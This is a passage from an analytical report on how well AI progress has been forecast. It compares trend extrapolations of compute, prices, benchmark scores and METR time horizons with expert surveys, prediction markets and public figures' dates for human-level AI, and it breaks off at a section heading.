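Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't seem to prevent forecasters from underestimating AI. Alexander notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but he includes them among those who underestimated AI. They may have learned the same assumptions from the same texts as everyone else, so their agreement with human forecasters adds little evidence. A method can also work well on average and still fail in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential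 areas.

Cotra's forecasts are some of the better evidence that AI progress in 2026 itself was surprising. Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% at the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. A habit of caution can't explain that underestimate, because Cotra had overestimated almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey for the end of 2025. Cotra also listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't manage by the end of 2026, expecting to be right about four. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

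## Extrapolated trends in compute, cost and benchmark scores

Many of the low forecasts for 2025 and 2026 came from people who expected fast progress to slow down. Mechanically extending the recent trend avoids that judgment, and individual XPT participants did no better than this method. But the forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. This choice can move a forecast of the time horizon by nearly a year, though it hardly matters for a model's training loss.

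### Fitting a line and testing it

Forecasters usually look for a scale on which a quantity's past looks like a straight line. For something that grows by a steady factor, such as computation, that is a log scale:

log y = a + bt

Here t is time, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. For benchmark scores, which can't pass 100%, forecasters use log-odds instead. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentage points.

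A curve that fits past data closely may still predict badly. To test its predictions, researchers fit it to only the earlier data and measure how far it misses the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data, with at least four or five points, and checked its predictions for the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This imitates real forecasting, except that they chose the eight curves after seeing all the data.

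### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly as companies use more compute, roughly according to a formula called a scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above c by about 11%.

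OpenAI tested such a forecast on GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast, made shortly after the training run started, predicted the final loss very accurately. OpenAI itself reported the forecast, after the result was known, but other researchers have found the same regularity many times. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes scaling laws for training loss as well established, even though it is about where scaling laws fail.

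OpenAI had advantages that most forecasters lack. It controlled the data and the training method, knew how much compute it would use, and had to wait only months for the answer. Its forecast was also conditional on that amount of compute. Someone predicting the lowest loss any company will reach in 2030 must first predict how much compute companies will use, and any error in that estimate carries over to the predicted loss.

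### Training compute

Training compute has been much harder to extrapolate. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or growth of about 11.5 times a year. The trend soon slowed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites a 2022 estimate that the compute in large runs doubled about every nine months. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months.

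These rates give very different forecasts. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold at the 2018 rate, about 100-fold at the 2022 rate, and between 1,000-fold and 3,000-fold at the 2024 rate. Models that calculate a date for AGI also use such growth rates, so an error in the rate can affect those dates too.

More recent figures for related quantities suggest that even the 2024 rate may be hard to sustain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year while capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of all capacity rises 1.8-fold a year, or more than tenfold in four years, which can't continue for long. However, a single company can grow faster than the total for a while. A November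 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Companies can also change what they use compute for. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster who extended the trend to OpenAI's next major model would have wrongly predicted an increase.

### The price of a given capability

The direction of AI prices is much easier to predict than how fast they will change. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games over three years. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7-fold to 10-fold on games.

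Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. The changing rate makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose a model has just become able to answer a certain kind of question for a dollar. Over two years, the price would fall about 170-fold at the average rate, about 5,600-fold at the initial rate, and about 350-fold if the rate declined steadily (on a log scale) from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the price would be under five cents after two years.

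Other researchers have found different rates of price decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. A token is a small piece of text, and AI companies charge by the token. The price per token can fall faster than the price of an answer if newer models write more tokens per answer.

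Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two further problems. Investors pay for some of the price cuts by covering AI companies' losses, so prices may be falling faster than costs. And the price of finished work includes the cost of failed attempts and human checking, which is probably falling more slowly than the price of benchmark answers.

Roodman and Bye's comparison with other technologies also helps explain why OpenAI's 2018 compute trend had to end. They say AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as compute. On a log scale, that means compute gets cheaper by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. If that rate had held from 2018, spending would have had to grow about 7.5-fold a year for training compute to grow 11.5-fold. The cost of a training run would have risen from $1 million to over $20 billion in five years.

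### Scores on single benchmarks

Companies can predict a model's loss before they train it, but they mostly want to know what the model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues examined how well loss predicts scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed a simple relationship, in which scores follow a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

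The way a task is scored can make a model's score rise suddenly. If a model gets credit only for ten correct steps in a row, and its accuracy on each step goes from 80% to 90% to 95%, its score goes from 11% to 35% to 60%. Measuring accuracy per step would show steady progress. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the measure helps with some tasks but leaves others just as hard to predict.

Small changes to the set-up could also change the trend. Two research groups tested ten of the same tasks. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean trend. On another test, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. One group's models had at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than today's best systems, so the 39% may not apply to those systems.

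Loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that this holds even when researchers change the model's size or design. Average scores over many tasks are also easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel. In a 2024 study, David Owen predicted scores for models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a large set of tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks.

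Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two predicted the score directly from the model's release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used that to predict the score. One measure was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. The other was the first principal component, a single number that captures about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean square) on held-out data, in percentage points.

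| Steps in the forecast | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

In this small test on AI itself, decomposing the forecast into two steps helped in three of four cases and made the forecast much worse in the fourth. There were few record-setting models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

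In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 via Elo ratings. We can use Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 to compare these forecasts with the median forecasts of the AI Digest's readers.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

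The mechanical forecasts were slightly better on the first two benchmarks and much worse on the third. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low, because they had only METR's results and METR had not tried hard to get the best performance out of each model. Such effort can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with a simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues also published separate forecasts for simple set-ups, of 54% on SWE-bench and 55% on Cybench, but those can't be tested against the best scores at the end of 2025.

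Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025. The interval was more useful than the central forecast because it included the actual date, but an interval of nearly eight years doesn't rule out much.

### The METR time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids the 100% limit on benchmark scores, because tasks can always get longer. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on it, and fits a curve for the chance of success. In log-odds, the curve is a straight line:

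log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

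METR estimated a time horizon of a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, though the doubling time for recent models looked closer to four months. Starting from one hour, a horizon would reach 2.4 hours after nine months at the slower rate and 4.8 hours at the faster one. In November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

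The faster trend's forecast was almost exactly right, but one measurement isn't enough to confirm the trend. METR's 95% interval for this model included both forecasts, running from less than two hours to more than twenty. The starting value was also uncertain. Starting from 50 minutes, METR's original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have given a faster forecast of 4.0 hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its task set and recalculated the doubling times. The table uses three of these doubling times to extrapolate from a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late November 2025. The last column shows when the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours).

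| Data used for the fit | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | A month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, new tasks | 196.5 days | 17 hours | August 2028 |
| Models since 2023, old tasks | 165.3 days | 22 hours | March 2028 |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 130.8 days | 33 hours | September 2027 |

All three forecasts use the same method and starting point. Leaving out the models from before 2023 brings the date forward by 11 months on the new tasks and by about half that on the old tasks. Todd faced the same choice in early 2025 and often took a value midway between the two options.

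Even the fastest of these trends soon looked too slow. It gives a time horizon of about 10 hours for mid-April 2026, and the slowest gives about 8. A Globaia explainer reports that METR's measurements had reached roughly 17 hours by that month, which the slowest trend wouldn't reach until November. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and had already warned in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. When a model completes nearly every task, its measured horizon depends on a handful of very long ones, so the exact value means little.

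### Trend breaks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI compared eight curves to find out whether progress had sped up. On three of four measures, including the time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

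The winning curve would not have helped a forecaster in early 2024, because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until that September. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before those models appeared, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that showed it rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models to do better. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. It gave models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies had not been training them for that kind of work. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning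 models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports scores for 264 models. The index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. An index like this should be easier to extrapolate than a single benchmark, for the same reason that Owen's averages are.

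It also provides a rare mechanical forecast with exact dates and intervals. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release, and found growth of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. It then extended the line week by week to the start of 2027. The forecast for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

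The next record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was well inside the interval. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That was six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the recent rate, and almost exactly at the top of the interval. About one outcome in twenty should fall above a correct 90% interval, so the score was surprising but did not refute the forecast. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average, enough to determine whether Fable 5.2 falls inside or outside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI may be speeding up AI research, but they call the score "just one data point".

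The newer trend still did far better than the older one. The line for non-reasoning models, extended to the same week, gives about 146, which is 28 points too low. A forecaster who recognised the break in 2024 could be roughly right two years later.

A high score on the index doesn't show that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The trend line gives an expected score for any date, but anyone using it to forecast when AGI will arrive has to decide what score would be enough.

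### Technologies outside AI

Other industries have much longer records for testing extrapolation. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used the costs and production of 62 technologies to test six rules for predicting later costs from earlier ones. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two rules give similar predictions because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a 20% fall per doubling is also a 20% fall every three years.

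This is encouraging for forecasts of quantities with long, steady records. But technologies with such records are probably the ones that succeeded, since price records usually end when companies stop making a product. Nagy and colleagues' results are also about costs, so they are more relevant to forecasting the price of a given AI capability than to forecasting when a new one will appear.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared these rules with expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took past expert forecasts for six energy technologies, generated mechanical forecasts from the data available at the time, and compared both with the costs in 2019. Overall, the medians of the mechanical forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs much more often. The experts'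 ranges for 2030 tended to be narrower than the mechanical ones.

The nearest equivalent for AI compares Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts with those of the AI Digest's readers, and neither method was clearly more accurate. That comparison covered only three benchmarks over one year, too little to show whether Meng and colleagues' result applies to AI.

Both methods in the energy study also underestimated progress on almost all of the technologies, probably because government policies and market changes made costs fall faster than before. Averaging the experts' forecasts with the mechanical ones would not have corrected this. The mechanical forecasts were based on earlier costs and so did not include the effect of those changes, which most of the experts had not foreseen.

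## Dates for human-level AI given directly by researchers, panels and public figures

Extending a trend gives an expected benchmark score for any future date, but nobody knows what score would amount to human-level AI, so most published dates come from asking people. The longest series of answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The survey covers high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and narrow tasks, some of which AI has since done.

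### Who answered the surveys

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to every author at six leading AI publication venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. According to its *FAQ* on methods, 15% took the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to answer so that it wouldn't hear only from enthusiasts. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The December 2024 round was smaller, and its results were published in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

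The response rate was 15%, which could have biased the results, though the known biases look small. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

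Who is surveyed matters more. The AI Digest's readers gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, under a definition that the AI Futures Project notes covered only cognitive tasks.

### From three answers to a probability curve

Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Half of them see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three dates and give a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a smooth and lopsided curve, to each person's points, and then average the curves:

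F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i assigns to the milestone being feasible by year t. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In one bad case Adamczewski found, the fitted curve turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. But when he used curves that match every answer exactly, the aggregate barely changed.

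The method of averaging matters more. The published method gives an 80% chance of full automation of labor by 2843, because many respondents think it is extremely far off. Adamczewski instead takes the median and pools the questions about HLMI and full automation, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He says he is very unsure that the median is the better choice.

Researchers also disagree more than the aggregate shows. In the pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for automation by 2048. For full automation by 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so hardly any respondents gave an answer near the average, which is close to 50%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

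### How the forecasts of narrow tasks turned out

In early 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the 2016 forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. As a group, the researchers had predicted the overall pace well. Rethink Priorities judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, and would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

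The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have matched their score of 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in advance. Rounding doesn't seem to explain the weak result. Rethink Priorities rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability in the survey, but drawing straight lines between the published answers gives almost the same score, 0.22. With that method, the researchers' forecasts averaged 37% for the tasks AI went on to manage and 25% for the others.

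Some of the outcomes are debatable. The survey counts a task as feasible if a leading company could do it within a year of trying, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that is true. Rethink Priorities revised its judgments on two tasks after readers objected, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A commenter who had been doing a similar check agreed that the 2016 forecasts looked well calibrated but found the 2022 ones far worse, because respondents expected even a task that AI could already do to be years away. The commenter concluded that the 2016 group had probably been lucky.

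The question itself may be part of the problem. AI Impacts kept asking about every task on its list, whether or not AI had already done it, and respondents who are asked how many years a task will take may assume that it hasn't been done yet. This could also help explain why 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023 the aggregate forecast was that AI would prove theorems worth publishing in top journals in 22 years, and solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, in 2050. According to Todd, respondents in December 2024 expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. The date had apparently moved four years later during a period of rapid progress, although the two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers.

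AI solved such a problem in September 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by that date. By the survey's definition, the task had become feasible up to a year before it was solved, and the implied chance of feasibility a full year earlier was under 2%.

The 2016 respondents look better here. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to generate and prove such publishable theorems within ten years, and a 50% chance within 50 years. AI's results in 2026 came close to their 10th percentile, so their forecast allowed for this outcome even though their median date was 40 years later.

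### Thirteen years earlier in one year

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, and then 13 years earlier in about 15 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier over the same 15 months. The dates for the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average.

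The news affected the aggregate forecasts more than the narrow ones, but by less than the calendar dates suggest, because distant dates have more room to move. The time remaining until HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the time until full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both cuts of about 35%. If a task was forecast to be ten years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, eight years would remain in 2023, a cut of 20%.

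The two aggregate forecasts also agree much better about the change than about the level.

### Why the wording changes the date

Adamczewski published the median answers before any curve fitting. These are from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
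| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a set number of years gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve fitting, the 50% dates are 17 and 34 years away, respectively. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference comes from the question rather than the respondents. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and weight them equally.

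Grace (2022) reports the same comparison for the previous survey. People who named years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 29 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 46 years away. Both figures then fell by 12 years, so the gap stayed at 17. The surveys are therefore fairly good for detecting that opinion has moved, even though the date depends on how AI Impacts asks the question.

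Nobody has established the cause. Most respondents may have no date in mind until someone asks, and then base their answer on how the question is framed. Someone asked to name a year may choose a round number of years from now, such as 20. Someone asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years may treat those as the reasonable range and give a high probability only at 40.

The forecasts for HLMI and full automation are even further apart, at 24 and 93 years. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about the adoption of AI despite being told to consider only feasibility. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

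The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date, just as listing the requirements for an event leads them to judge it less likely. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations, where AI has since advanced especially fast.

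Survey respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered while they had worked in it. As a rough extrapolation, the median field would reach that level in 19 years if it continued at the same pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey as a whole "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

These gaps imply a minimum error. If two random halves of a population give 17 and 34 years for the same event, at least one answer is wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more. If HLMI and full automation would arrive at about the same time, at least one of the two answers, 24 and 93 years, is wrong by a factor of about two or more.

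How the question is asked also affects forecasts of narrow tasks, though less strongly. In 2016, people asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-40 pop song said within ten years, while people asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. But in a sample of ten tasks, Rethink Priorities found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five tasks, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

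### Dates that have already failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Both dates passed decades ago.

Simon's narrow forecast about chess was no better. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so that forecast was too short by a factor of about four. Simon's forecast for machines that can do any work is already too short by a factor of three. He misjudged the pace of the whole field, so predicting a specific event did not make his forecast more accurate.

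The best-known review of such dates is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace later traced this second finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was an error.

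Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, an article about the 2023 survey, still repeats the finding, citing 2012 research as showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. No study could have shown that in 2012, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The mistake doesn't affect the clustering at around 20 years, but the collection includes only people who chose to publish a date, and they may differ from those who didn't.

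### Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Metaculus's main AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on MMLU, and solve most of a set of interview-level programming problems. These tests avoid a vague definition of AGI and allow the question to resolve, but the date depends on whichever test AI passes last. A system could transform office work without resolving the question if it couldn't assemble the car.

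The median's move from about 2070 to about 2033 since 2020 may therefore partly reflect forecasters' expectations about robotics.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance by 2030 at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The question is still open. If Bostrom affirms it by 2030, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' will be 0.83, and the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, both scores will be close to zero, and the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.

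The superforecasters gave the same event a 21% chance by 2050. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters answered a different AGI question, and their answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

### LEAP and questions decided by opinion

LEAP's superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports the experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts' overall chance of AGI as 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between the last two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes their forecast seem about seven years too early.

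A majority of the panel decides whether AGI exists, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Experts may be slow to agree or may raise their standards as AI improves. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050. The institute also describes the question slightly differently in two places, comparing AI with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text and with top human performance in a footnote.

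The institute first misreported the results of a related LEAP question, saying that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts to predict what share of panelists would choose that scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. That predicted share can differ from the probability an expert gives the scenario. For example, an expert might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose the scenario if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expert would then predict a share of about 23%, more than twice their probability of rapid progress. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its wording.

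The AGI question doesn't have that flaw, because it asks for the probability of a majority. A panel of experts can also recognise a breakthrough that a literal rule like the Clay institute's failed to anticipate. But a question decided by vote gives forecasters weaker feedback than a benchmark does, since they can blame a miss on the voters.

### Dates from named people

| Forecaster | Prediction | State in December 2026 |
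|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI exceeds any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Date passed; no agreed test |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI "probably" during the current US presidential term | Open until January 2029 |
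| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end | Open |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2011 | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, with a mean date of 2028 | Open |

None of the first four gave a numerical probability, so none can receive a Brier score. Musk's prediction comes closest to a recent failure, but its defenders can choose a test of intelligence that AI had already passed.

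Hassabis's forecast has since moved closer to those of his rivals. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, which moved his range from 2030–2035 to about 2028–2029 in 14 months. Legg's forecast has hardly changed in 15 years. In November, he gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a less demanding milestone, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). A calibrated forecaster's date should move later as time passes without AGI, so keeping it fixed for 15 years is justified only if there was enough good news about AI to offset this.

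### Have the revisions been predictable?

The surveys show little of the one-way revision that would suggest bias. Their dates for HLMI have moved earlier each time, but the change from 2016 to 2022 was tiny, and the date for full automation moved 28 years later before it moved 48 years earlier. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, experts questioned in 2012 and 2013 expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% between about 2040 and 2050. That is earlier than the 2016 result, but the older survey's definition of HLMI was also easier to meet.

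Forecasts for narrow tasks have also moved in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that recontacted people from the 2016 survey, found that respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. By 2022, most of the tasks compared with 2016 had later forecast dates. The samples and wordings differ, but the survey dates have not moved steadily earlier, as those from Metaculus and some individual forecasters have.

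In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with the rise of humans as the top level. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, even though some people's ratings fell. Across the two groups, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

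Revisions in November 2026 were much larger. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, had given even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who brought their dates forward, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The headline of one news report, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), quotes one such admission.

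One would expect a calibrated forecaster to make a big revision after surprising evidence, so this episode alone is no sign of bias. But the dozen people who changed their minds were all reacting to one report about one company, so their revisions are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Journalists also have more reason to quote people who have changed their minds than people who haven't, and Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

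Two of these forecasts have a deadline at the end of 2027. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by then, and Legg gave his milestone 65%. If both forecasts were about the same event, its arrival by the deadline would favour Legg by 6.5 to 1, and its absence would favour the researchers by about 2.6 to 1. But Legg's milestone is easier to reach than HLMI, so AI could meet it by then without proving the researchers wrong.

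## Models that compute a date from estimated parts

Composed forecasts calculate a date for HLMI from explicit parts, such as spending on AI and the efficiency of algorithms, whereas researchers who name a year rarely say how they arrived at it. None of the composed forecasts' headline dates has passed yet, but researchers have since measured several of the inputs, so we can see which were wrong and how far each error moved the date.

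### Biological anchors

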